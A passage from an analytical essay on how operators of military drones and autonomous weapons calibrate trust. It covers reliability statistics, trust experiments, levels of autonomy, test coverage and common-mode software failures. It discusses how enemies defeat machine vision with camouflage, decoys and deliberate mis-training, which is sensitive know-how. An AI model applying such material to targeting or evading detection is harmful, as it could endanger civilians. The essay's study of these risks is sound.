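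A combined record can hide the problem. If 90 percent of past reports came from the setting where half the vehicles were hostile, the overall share of correct reports is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.68, or about 0.92. That is above 0.9, so an operator who goes by the overall record will rely on every report. Out of 100 reports, about 4.5 of the 90 from the first setting would be wrong, as would about 3.2 of the 10 from the second. The second setting would thus produce a tenth of the reports but about 40 percent of the wrongful strikes. The operator's trust matches the overall record but is too high for the quieter road, a failure of temporal specificity. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct this, and would make the operator more certain of the 0.92 figure.

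The calculation changes if the operator has time to check. Suppose looking at the image always reveals the truth, but some targets escape during the delay, making the expected harm from looking a fifth of the harm from a miss. Striking without looking is then worthwhile only if 9 × (1 − p) is less than 0.2, which requires p, the chance that the report is right, to exceed 0.978. Holding fire without looking makes sense only if p is below 0.2. In between, the operator should look, including when the report has a 0.95 chance of being right. Real checks are less reliable, but a fairly good one that lets few targets escape still raises the standard that an unchecked report has to meet.

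However bad a miss would be, the law of war forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify that a target is military. The formula includes neither limit. A commander who considered a miss as bad as a wrongful strike would lower the threshold to 0.5, and nearly half the strikes could then hit harmless vehicles. The inequality can therefore give an operator a reason to hold fire, but a high p does not by itself make a strike lawful.

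### One faulty drone among four

Operators can judge a machine partly by how other machines perform, which psychologists call system-wide trust. With component-specific trust, they judge each machine separately. In laboratory tasks such as reading gauges, Keller and Rice found in 2010 that one unreliable aid lowered people's trust in reliable aids that did a similar job. When later experiments gave participants accuracy figures and feedback, their answers improved, but system-wide trust remained the dominant strategy.

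Shaw and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with drones, in the experiment with 161 students described in the first section. The four groups differed in whether the first drone was faulty or perfect and whether students received accuracy rates and feedback. Shaw's team expected the faulty drone to lower trust in all four drones equally, and the information to undo part of that effect.

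The trust ratings largely supported this, since only the informed students singled out the faulty drone. Their trust had become more specific to individual components, but their performance hardly improved.

Part of the reason may be that students who know a drone is right 70 percent of the time still don't know which of its labels are wrong. To check a label, they had at most 2.5 seconds to read the photograph. Suppose, for illustration, that a student who checks identifies 85 percent of vehicles correctly and always follows their own reading. Across the four drones, the student would average about 96 percent correct by checking only the faulty drone, 92.5 percent by accepting every label without looking, and 85 percent by checking every drone. In this example, distrusting all four drones is worse than trusting all four, because the student replaces the other three drones' perfect labels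 with imperfect readings.

The design also does not show whether the accuracy rates or the feedback improved the ratings, because the informed students received both together. An armed force can easily print accuracy rates in a briefing, but immediate feedback on every label is much harder to supply in combat. If the feedback caused most of the improvement, a briefing might achieve little.

*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, but its findings are less favourable. It reports that when one drone was inaccurate and students had performance information, they were less accurate, checked more labels, spent longer checking, and rated the other drones as less trustworthy even though these were always right. The two accounts are compatible if this comparison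 was with informed students whose drones were all perfect. The information could then have helped students rate the faulty drone differently from the others, even though they still trusted the good drones less than they should have.

### When distrust should spread

One drone's failure can be good evidence about another, although the experiments treat system-wide trust as a bias. If one of four drones mistakes a farm trailer for a rocket launcher because of the recognition software they all run, the other three will probably make the same mistake at the next farm, but they won't if the cause is a cracked lens on the first drone.

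Suppose the operator finds that the first drone is right only 70 percent of the time. The cause could be a software fault in all four drones or a damaged camera on that one, and the operator thinks the two are equally likely. The second drone is also right 70 percent of the time if the fault is in the software, but always right if the fault is in the first drone's camera. The best estimate for the second drone is therefore 85 percent. That is below a threshold of 90 percent, so the operator should stop relying on the second drone's unchecked reports, even though that drone has made no known mistake. The estimate rises above 90 percent only if the chance of a shared fault is below one in three.

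The second drone's own record should soon outweigh this suspicion. If it had the software fault, it would get ten labels in a row right only about 3 percent of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). After ten confirmed successes, the operator should put the chance of a shared fault at a little under 3 percent and expect the drone to be right about 99 percent of the time. This requires somebody to confirm the labels, and Shaw's uninformed students had no feedback. They also had no reason to think that the four drones used different software, so treating them alike was not obviously a mistake. It was a mistake for the informed students, who knew that three of the drones were perfect.

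Shaw leaves open whether people would be more likely to judge each drone individually if the drones were of different types. Shaw adds that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only when the drones' functions really differ.

Agreement between drones is also weaker evidence when they share software. On the road where one vehicle in ten is hostile, a single "hostile" report has a 0.68 chance of being right. If a second drone with equally good but independent recognition also reports the truck as hostile, the chance rises to about 0.98. If the second drone runs the same software, views the truck from a similar angle and makes the same errors, its report barely changes the chance. An operator who expects drones with the same software to share faults should therefore not count their agreement as confirmation.

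Experienced operators may be better than students at judging each drone separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues put 13 current and retired fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, a pilot watched four drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included an unreliable drone, but its presence did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, but this had no detectable effect. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about differences between the drones.

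With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons asked for replication. The pilots differed from Shaw's students in their task as well as their experience, because they had to look for errors in individual drones. A pilot looking for the faulty drone will probably judge each one's reliability separately, even without any special skill in trusting machines.

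In a swarm, where each drone adjusts its movements to its nearest neighbours, it makes less sense to judge each drone's trustworthiness separately. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that varied how many members of a simulated swarm were degraded. As degradation increased, people became less willing to rely on the swarm, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets it found. They also judged it to be worse at finding targets and exploring terrain. The loss of trust could be a bias, since the swarm's results did not explain it. It could also be sensible caution, because a swarm that still finds its targets with several damaged members may have little spare capacity. Capiola and colleagues recommend displays that show both the swarm's performance and its condition, so that people don't abandon a swarm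 that still works or over-trust one that is doing badly.

### Measuring trust

Judging whether trust is calibrated requires measuring it. Researchers mainly do this by asking people about their trust, observing their behavior, or estimating trust during the task.

Questionnaires come closest to the definition of trust as an attitude, and they are easy enough to give to soldiers on field exercises. Their biggest weakness for measuring calibration is that a rating such as 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular level of accuracy. Researchers can test resolution by checking whether ratings rise and fall with a drone's accuracy, but to test calibration they must first decide what rating a drone that is right 95 percent of the time should get. They could avoid this problem by asking operators to estimate the chance that the drone's next "hostile" report is right, then comparing the estimates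 with the outcomes.

Trust ratings also depend on who gives them. In a survey of 38 drone operators, Grindley found that those with at least 100 hours of experience in crewed aircraft rated drone systems as significantly less trustworthy than the others did, although both groups were similarly inclined to trust automation in general. The former pilots may have learned what to look for, or they may have compared drones with a cockpit they preferred, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

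General attitudes towards automation can even be misleading. Lee and See review an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman sorted people by their scores on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7 percent. This may be because trusting people adjust better to what a machine can do. A commander who used such a questionnaire to screen out complacent operators might therefore remove some of the best monitors. Operators also fill in most questionnaires after the task, when they may have forgotten how their trust changed during it.

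Researchers can also measure trust through behaviour, without interrupting the operator, by counting how often the operator opens the image to check the drone's label, overrides the drone or hands it a task. In a separate experiment on risk, Shaw's team used interventions in an automated teammate's zone as a measure of trust. But time pressure and unit rules also affect whether an operator checks a label, so the count may be a poor measure of what the operator thinks of the drone.

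Live trust ratings are meant to catch changes that a questionnaire after the mission would miss. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, a study from the training company CAE, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience hunt air defences in an F-16 simulator with the help of four drones. Software combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five possible targets per mission, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Some of the scores were misleading. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet, which blinked if 45 seconds passed without a rating.

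Trust averaged 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were good or began well, and 2.37 where they were bad or began badly. It did not change significantly when accuracy changed mid-mission. People seem to have formed a view from the first few recommendations and kept it, which would be poor temporal specificity. Two problems weaken this evidence. According to the paper's text, the mission that began well had three good recommendations out of five and the one that began badly had two, so the totals differed as well as the order. The paper's table of conditions also lists different sequences from its text.

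The live trust ratings had no significant relationship with how accurately participants identified targets or how often they followed recommendations. Trust scores from a questionnaire after each mission correlated with accuracy at 0.41 and with following recommendations at 0.48. Good recommendations could explain both correlations, since they make people more accurate, more compliant and more trusting.

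Scielzo and Lin also tried to infer trust from wrist sensors, but they lost much of the data to experimenters' errors and interference from the simulator's metal shell. The remaining heart-rate readings differed slightly around the moments when participants learned whether they had been right. Heart rate is an unconvincing measure of trust in any case, because fear, effort and surprise affect it too.

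Asking for ratings every 45 seconds also takes attention away from the mission. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, try to reduce the number of questions by predicting trust from what the machine has just done. In simplified form, their model is

T(next) = a × T(now) + b × P + g × w,

where T is the supervisor's trust, P is the machine's recent performance, and w stands for conditions that stay constant during the task. The numbers a, b and g determine how much each of these counts. They take one set of values when performance is below a cut-off and another when it is above, so the model can represent somebody who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly. To fit it, the researchers collected responses from 51 people supervising a simulated group of robots that searched for survivors. They then grouped people with similar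 responses, so that a new supervisor would need to answer only a few questions before the model could borrow the numbers of a suitable group.

Such a model might eventually let a display react to over-trust before the operator acts on it. In combat, however, the model would often lack its main input, which is how each task turned out. The search team could count the survivors it had found, but a drone operator may never learn whether the last truck was hostile. If the model treats every unchallenged label as a success, it could predict rising trust while the software is getting worse. Williams and colleagues also estimate only the operator's trust. To detect over-trust, the display would need to compare that estimate with one of the drone's trustworthiness in the same conditions.

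### Whether trust explains anything beyond reliance

Shaw notes that some researchers, including Sidney Dekker and David Woods, doubt that trust is worth studying empirically at all. The difficulty of measuring trust supports this more basic objection. If workload or the rules predict what operators do, and trust ratings do not, then designers could study workload and the rules directly without studying trust.

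Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this view in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. They tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, at the Army's aeromedical laboratory. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators managed four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, monitoring systems, handling radio messages and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent in the other two.

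Neither the aviators' general propensity to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it, and its reliability made no significant difference. The task and workload did matter, as the aviators handed over tracking and resource management more often than the other tasks and were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. Each additional 10 percent of task time with the automation engaged was associated with an improvement of about one point in the task score.

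These results cast serious doubt on the idea that a trust questionnaire can predict behaviour in a busy cockpit. They give less reason to doubt that trust itself affects reliance. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, and nobody's life depended on the automation. More importantly, the decision to rely on a machine has a threshold. If automation that is right 70 percent of the time is already worth using, an aviator should use it at both 70 and 90 percent, and may reasonably trust it more at 90 without using it any differently. We should therefore expect a weak correlation between trust and use when all the values of p lie on the same side of the threshold. A better test would put the two reliability levels on opposite sides, for instance by penalising errors so heavily that only the 90 percent version was worth using.

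Lee and See had already written that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. That defence is fair but somewhat weak, since almost any result is compatible with it. More usefully, they expect trust to guide people most when a machine is too complex to understand fully and the situation calls for behaviour that procedures cannot prescribe. The aviators' tasks were short and of a familiar type, with a score to pursue and a prompt when they fell behind, so they had comparatively little need of trust to guide them.

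When an operator approves each strike, an armed force could do much of its oversight without measuring trust. It could record which labels the operator checks, compare the approvals with the outcomes, and reduce the number of drones if the checks become careless. When a drone selects its own targets, the force has no approvals to count, and a record of overrides may come too late. Before launch, it can examine only what the operator expects the drone to do and how well those expectations fit the place the drone is going.

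## What an operator must know as the machine becomes more independent

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides control over any autonomous system into predicting what it will do and correcting it when the prediction fails. A pilot who steers a drone by hand has little need to predict its behavior, because the pilot can correct errors as they happen. If the drone flies out of radio range and then chooses a target, nobody can correct it, so control depends on what someone predicted before launch.

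### One drone in four designs

Suppose engineers build four versions of a small attack drone. All have the same airframe, camera and warhead, but each leaves more of the mission to software than the one before.

A pilot steers the first version into the target over a radio link. The pilot needs to know the drone's range, how it handles in a crosswind and how late the picture arrives. With a delay of half a second, a truck doing 54 kilometres an hour is 7.5 metres ahead of where the screen shows it. The pilot has to predict what the software will do only when the link fails, because the drone then follows a stored rule, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying home.

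The second version follows stored rules for the whole flight. The operator enters a list of points, and the drone flies from one to the next and dives on the last. The operator must now know the drone's current mode and the rules for that mode. If the satellite navigation signal disappears, the drone might circle, land, or carry on by compass and clock. If the operator takes over briefly to avoid a power line, it might rejoin the route at the next point or turn back for the one it missed. The manual covers these cases, so an operator who knows the mode and the rules can predict most of the flight. The drone does not check what is on the ground, so it will dive on the last point whether a rocket launcher or a school bus is there.

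With the third version, the operator selects a truck on the screen and leaves the final approach to the drone. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes Ukrainian Bumblebee drones with software that picks out a target, locks on and homes in, with or without a pilot and even under jamming. The software homes in by keeping the chosen object in the middle of the picture. Whether it stays on the right object depends on what the camera can tell apart, so the operator must know the camera's limits. A camera 640 pixels wide with a 40-degree field of view covers about 730 metres at a distance of one kilometre, which makes a seven-metre truck six pixels long. At 200 metres the truck is about 31 pixels long. Locking on from a kilometre away means relying on the software to follow six pixels past hedges, smoke and other trucks. Waiting until 200 metres gives a better lock but may bring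 the drone within range of a jammer before it has locked on.

The operator of the fourth version gives it a type of target, an area and a time limit, such as rocket launchers in one valley for the next two hours. The operator still needs to know its modes, rules and sensor limits, but also how the software applies these instructions. It treats anything that closely matches its training pictures as a rocket launcher, which might include a launcher that burned out last week or a farm trailer loaded with pipes.

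The operator also needs to know how the software ranks its options. Say the drone finds two launchers and scores each by multiplying its confidence by 100 and subtracting 20 points if a house is nearby. The launcher beside a house, with a confidence of 0.95, scores 75. The one in an open field, with a confidence of 0.70, scores 70, so the drone attacks the launcher beside the house. With a penalty of 30 points, it would have attacked the one in the field. An operator who has heard only that the drone "avoids houses" would wrongly expect it to attack the launcher in the field, even though the software has not malfunctioned.

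Finally, the operator must know when the drone is outside its operating limits, whether its software can detect this, and what the drone does next. If dust fills the valley, the drone might hold fire, or it might keep scoring blurred shapes as if the air were clear.

A crew aboard an aircraft supplies much of this knowledge unasked. Johnson (2016), in *Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements*, compares a US Navy helicopter that scouts beyond radio range of its ship with an imagined drone that does the same job. The helicopter's crew come back into range, report in a format the ship expects, and say if they are unsure. To find out what people would need to know about the drone, Johnson separates its non-reasoning functions, which read databases, solve equations and run sensors, from its reasoning functions, which look for the best option,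 match images and make comparisons. This division also helps with the four designs. The fourth version flies between points in the same way as the second, so its operator can trust that part of it on the same grounds, and the additional burden comes from the reasoning functions.

*Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) reproduces a list of questions that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expects people to ask about an opaque AI system: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. A manual for the second version could answer nearly all of these. A manual for the fourth could explain how to correct an error if a link exists, but most of the other answers would have to come from trials.

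A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 fell somewhere between the third and fourth designs. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, an operator programs such a drone to fly to a site such as a petrol station, where the drone picks its own final target. Until then, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone's makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded, killing three people. This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage. If it is right, the operator could have known exactly how well the drone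 recognised tanks and still not have known where it would explode, because the drone failed at steering.

How much freedom a weapon has matters even when the recognition software is identical. Scharre compares the HARM, an American missile that homes on radars, with Israel's Harpy. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and is of little use unless the crew fire it at a known or likely radar, so they can consider what is near that radar. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so its crew can judge only whether it is acceptable to attack radars anywhere in the area. If both seekers mistook a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across one. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles. It could also patrol before any fighting had begun, so its operator would need to know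 what might make it fire the first shot.

### Six barriers to trust

In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board listed six characteristics that can undermine trust in a team of people and machines, even when designers have worked hard to make the machine competent and reliable.

First, machines may sense and reason differently from people. At dusk, a drone's thermal camera might pick up a hot engine and a row of warm tubes, while the operator's daylight camera shows a canvas roof marked with a red crescent. When the software and the operator disagree, the operator cannot easily tell which of them has missed something. Human intuition about what looks alike is a poor guide to what the software will confuse. Scharre describes an experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other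 objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Those networks date from around 2015, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes, but an operator would still need evidence about which mistakes they do make.

A machine may also lack awareness of itself and its surroundings. It can easily report a low battery, but detecting that conditions no longer match its designers' assumptions is much harder. If an enemy transmits false satellite navigation signals, the operator's map could show a drone over the correct valley while it searches another three kilometres away, where its own side keeps its launchers. Engineers can add software that compares incoming pictures with the training data and warns when they differ. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that judging such tools only by their accuracy overlooks how long they take to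 reach a decision. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers a kilometre while a detector gathers 40 seconds of pictures, and it could attack something before any warning comes.

The third barrier is low observability, predictability, directability and auditability. When a drone leaves a road and disappears behind a hill, observability lets the operator see that it turned to avoid a radar, predictability lets them know where it will come out, and directability lets them call it back. Auditability lets investigators find out afterwards why it turned. A weapon can have one of these without the others. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for communicating with an operator, so nobody could watch or redirect them in flight. But Ukrainian experts were able to examine an unencrypted computer from the drone that killed the three people, and Meduza reports that they found terrain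 images and code showing which targets it had been trained to attack. This audit, carried out by the enemy, was only partial, because a list of target types does not explain why the drone failed to get round the building.

People and machines may also have a poor understanding of each other's goals. The Board recalls airliner accidents of the 1990s in which the crew tried to continue an approach to the runway while the flight computer tried to abandon it. In the valley, an operator might send the drone to protect a convoy that is due in ten minutes. The software's goal is to destroy launchers, so it follows one that is driving away, which counts as success by its own scoring but leaves the road uncovered. More training might teach the operator to expect this, but the Board also wants machines to have more information about the operator's goals.

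An operator who understands all of this can still fail because of a poor interface. A drone that dives from 300 metres at 50 metres a second hits its target in six seconds. If the operator takes three seconds to notice a child beside the truck and another four to open a menu, select the drone and confirm the order to stop, the order comes a second too late. The Board mentions pointing and clicking with a mouse among the things that slow people down. Better displays and controls could save several of those seconds, though not all.

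The last barrier to calibrated trust is that some systems learn. A machine that changes with experience will eventually behave in ways its tests did not cover. An operator may return from two weeks' leave to find that the drone, updated with data from recent strikes, now attacks vehicles under netting that it used to ignore. Even if the operator's trust was well calibrated to the old version, it may not suit the new one. The Board suggests giving operators a training history for the machine, similar to a colleague's service record, or having people and machines rehearse missions together. Rehearsal seems more useful. Officers can interpret a service record because they know roughly what a person learns from a course or a deployment, but few could say how 200 new pictures will change a recognition network.

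### What a clean record proves

Operators who cannot find out how a drone ranks its options may rely on its record instead. The record gives real information, and we can calculate how much. If the drone fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

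(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 percent. A unit that flies 50 missions a day could therefore still have a failure every two days. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 clean trials.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. If 290 of the 300 trials took place in clear air and 10 in dust, the bound for dust alone is about 26 percent. A very large sample can also have few or no examples of some conditions. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of software that spots drones in photographs, finds that existing image collections often cover seasons and bad weather poorly. One collection of 85,904 real images contains no rain, snow or fog, so a perfect score on it would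 not show how well the software works in any of them.

The more independent the drone, the more conditions can affect its behaviour. The table below shows how many clean trials it would take to reach a 1 percent bound in every combination of conditions if each condition had five levels, such as five strengths of wind.

| Version | Conditions that affect it | Combinations | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
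| Fixed route | Wind, jamming | 25 | 7,500 |
| Homes on a chosen target | Also light, dust, nearby vehicles | 3,125 | 937,500 |
| Searches for targets | Also camouflage | 15,625 | 4,687,500 |

The choice of conditions is rough, and camouflage arguably affects homing too, but the general pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Testers can leave light and camouflage out of the fixed-route drone's trials because they know it never examines the ground. Knowing how a machine works makes its record more informative. Testing every combination for the searching drone would take about 257 years at 50 trials a day.

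Testing every combination of conditions is largely unnecessary. If dust degrades the camera by about the same amount in any wind, testers do not need to test dust separately at each wind speed. Many failures involve only one or two conditions, and with six conditions at five levels each, 25 well-chosen trials are enough to include every pair of levels. But those trials include at most a fifth of the combinations of three levels, so a drone that fails only when low sun, netting and parked civilian trucks occur together could easily pass all 25.

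Even clever sampling of test conditions will miss a condition that nobody listed. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Any tester could have foreseen the crossing, but the tests had not revealed how the software would respond.

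### An enemy who looks for the gaps

The calculation so far assumes that difficult conditions arise by chance. If the searching drone fails in 10 of its 15,625 combinations of conditions, and all combinations are equally common, it will fail about once in 1,560 missions, and 300 random trials have an 83 percent chance of finding none of the ten. An enemy who discovers one of them and can reproduce it with netting and a few parked trucks could make the drone fail on every mission there. The drone's earlier record would then no longer predict its performance on those missions, even though the drone itself had not changed.

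The Board calls this one of the main differences between military and commercial autonomy. A company can arrange its warehouse to suit the robots and leave the hard cases to its staff. An armed force has to work in whatever terrain it finds, may be unable to put people where the machine performs poorly, and faces an adversary who is trying to make the machine fail.

Recent studies suggest that machine vision has considerable weaknesses an enemy could exploit. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) examined military vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage in about 300 pictures, mostly taken close up and at ground level. The vehicles generally remained clearly visible, but similar types were hard to tell apart because the camouflage hid the details that distinguish them. For a weapon, this can be worse than missing the vehicle altogether.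 The test included the Leopard 2 and the T-90, and in Ukraine the first is normally a Ukrainian tank and the second a Russian one. Software that reliably finds a tank under netting but confuses the type could direct an attack at its own side.

Some camouflage is designed to fool detection software. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested whether a pattern designed for one type of scene would work elsewhere. It pasted camouflaged vehicles into new backgrounds with different weather and seasons, and the patterns still misled the detectors. *VFACamou* (2026) describes patterns for hiding people from moving drones. These patterns substantially reduced detection by several detectors. An enemy might not need to know exactly which software a drone runs, or to design a new pattern for every field. But neither study tested a weapon in service,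 and pasted backgrounds are easier to control than mud, shadow and engine heat.

Evidence from the battlefield is thinner. *Камуфляж «зебри»*, a Radio Svoboda article by Чаппл, reports that Russian forces have painted vehicles in zebra-like patterns to confuse Ukrainian drones. A pattern missing from a drone's database is supposed to make the drone less effective, which is plausible but is not a measurement. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes Russian decoy drones that cost less than $10,000 and carry a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar. They have drawn fire from interceptors that cost far more. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, but still calls their effect on automated classifiers a hypothesis and expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake, so any advantage may last only until the next update.

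That cycle of deception and retraining makes old records less useful. A drone's results from March show how it performed against the camouflage and decoys the enemy used then. By June the enemy may have changed both, and the drone's software may have changed too.

The Board warns that an adversary could "mis-train" a machine that learns by presenting it with misleading circumstances. If a drone learns from its strikes, an enemy might park cheap decoy launchers under red tarpaulins for a week, until the software treats red tarpaulins as a sign of a launcher. The drone might then attack farm trailers that have red tarpaulins.

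Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour. Fixed rules do not protect a weapon from this and may even make it easier. For example, an enemy who knows that a loitering munition dives on any matching radar signal can place a transmitter next to a clinic. Predictability therefore helps an operator mainly when the enemy cannot make the same prediction or cannot do much with it.

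### When every copy fails together

Drones that run the same software share its faults, so they can all misjudge a target in the same way at once. Scharre considers this a key difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that need a person's approval for each target, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether machines fail independently or all at once. If 100 drones each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, about one will fail each day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is less than one in a million. If they all share a flaw that some condition triggers on 1 percent of days, all 100 fail on those days and none fail on the others. The average is one failure a day in both cases. A commander can plan for independent failures by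 sending a few spare drones, but a shared flaw could lead to 100 attacks on the wrong targets before anybody understands what is happening.

A shared flaw also makes the fleet's record look better than it is. Thirty copies that fly ten missions each over the same range in the same week produce 300 trials. If none fails, the 1 percent bound on the failure rate is reasonable for faults that vary from one aircraft to another, such as loose connectors. For a flaw in the common software, the 300 trials are closer to one long test in one place. Sending eight F-22s instead of one likewise gave no protection against a fault that all eight carried.

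Differences among human operators offer less protection than Scharre's argument suggests if everyone receives the same wrong information. Operators who rely on one recognition program for target labels may approve the same false target across a whole front, particularly when they have no time to look for themselves. But engineers who find a flaw in shared software can correct it in every drone with one update, while retraining thousands of soldiers takes months. The update helps only after someone has noticed the flaw, and only with drones that are on the ground or within radio range.

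An armed force could instead buy drones with different recognition software. A mixed fleet is less likely to fail all at once, but its operators would have to learn several sets of sensor limits and rankings, and they might apply what they know about one drone to another. For a small unit with little time to train, these drawbacks could outweigh the benefit.

### How far this is a difference in kind

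Operators of autonomous weapons seem to need some of the same knowledge as operators of automated ones, because complex systems that follow rules can also surprise the people who operate them. The F-22s did so, as did US Patriot batteries when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Scharre also cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving trained pilots with an aircraft that was still flying normally. They misread its behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. Scharre attributes this partly to poor interfaces and opaque automation, both of which can occur in a machine that does not compose its own plans.

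*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 papers on autonomous weapons and concluded that nobody can fully assure their reliability, because subsystems interact unpredictably and military operations bring unexpected situations. Both reasons apply equally to a modern warship or fighter. Most of the Board's six barriers can also affect automated systems. For example, a drone on a fixed route may have a confusing display or accept a false navigation signal.

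An autonomous machine is not always hard to predict. Scharre argues that complex autonomous systems, often misunderstood as unpredictable, may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but that nobody can verify this for all conditions. A planner confined to a small box over open water, for example, may be easier to predict than a rule-based system with many settings.

Krause treats autonomy in defence as a matter of degree that depends on the command relationship between people and the machine, the decisions people delegate to it, and how mature and reliable it is. This is probably right about how often machines surprise people. A narrow planner may surprise them much less often than a complicated autopilot does.

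But the "degree" view does not cover everything that changes between the third version of the drone and the fourth. When the F-22s' computers shut down, engineers could say that the software was wrong. When the searching drone attacks the launcher beside the house, its software has worked as designed, and what surprises the operator is the value it assigns to the house. The fixed-route drone has no such value for its operator to misunderstand. A defender of the "degree" view can reply that an operator could learn the 20-point penalty like any other rule. That is true of the simple formula, but much less so of a trained network whose preferences nobody can write down.

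The difference in kind is therefore in what the operator has to know. Moving from a simple autopilot to a complicated one means learning more modes and rules. An operator who moves from the homing drone to the searching one also has to learn the software's criteria for a good target and the trade-offs it makes to hit one, even if the searching drone has the better record.

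## Trust in a machine's predictability and trust in its reasons

An operator who has learned that the searching drone takes 20 points off for a nearby house knows something about why it attacks one launcher and spares another. Heather Roff, who has studied autonomous weapons at Arizona State University and Oxford, and David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, think soldiers need this kind of knowledge before they can trust such a weapon. They also think armed forces give soldiers no way to get it. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, and in the slides of a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, argue roughly as follows:

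1. People can trust something because they can predict what it will do, or because they understand why it acts as it does.
2. Predictability is enough for equipment, because the "why" of a rifle or a truck is purely mechanical.
3. Soldiers need to understand one another's reasons, because battlefields change quickly and training cannot cover every situation.
4. Autonomous weapons can behave in new ways even in familiar settings, so they will not be predictable enough in war.
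5. Soldiers therefore need to understand a weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions, much as they understand a comrade's.
6. Current methods of buying weapons, training soldiers and deploying both prevent that understanding.

The conclusion is that a soldier currently has no way to trust an autonomous weapon. The slides call trust in a machine's predictability "thin" and trust in its reasons "thick". They describe the result as a paradox in which more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

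Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, gives an example of each kind of trust. He trusts a computer because he knows how it behaves, including when it will break down, and would stop trusting it if it started to surprise him. His wife sometimes surprises him, but he trusts her because of what he knows about her beliefs, values and personality. A platoon commander can trust a soldier in the same way. If the soldier is guarding a bridge when refugees approach with an enemy vehicle close behind, the commander may be unable to predict what the soldier will do, but may know that the soldier will not fire through the refugees.

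Roff and Danks's argument covers only some of the weapons that US policy calls autonomous. It applies to machines that select and engage targets without an operator, respond to changes in context, and plan beyond their immediate goal. Israel's Harpy does the first but barely does the other two, so thin trust may be all its crew needs.

### How much an operator has to predict

Whether autonomous weapons will be too unpredictable depends on what an operator has to predict. Danks's example of a justified surprise is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was right, though no human player would have made it. Anyone could have predicted that AlphaGo would play a legal move and try to win, even though nobody foresaw this particular move. Similarly, an operator doesn't need to know which of 59,049 routes a drone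 will take if all of them stay over open water and away from shipping lanes.

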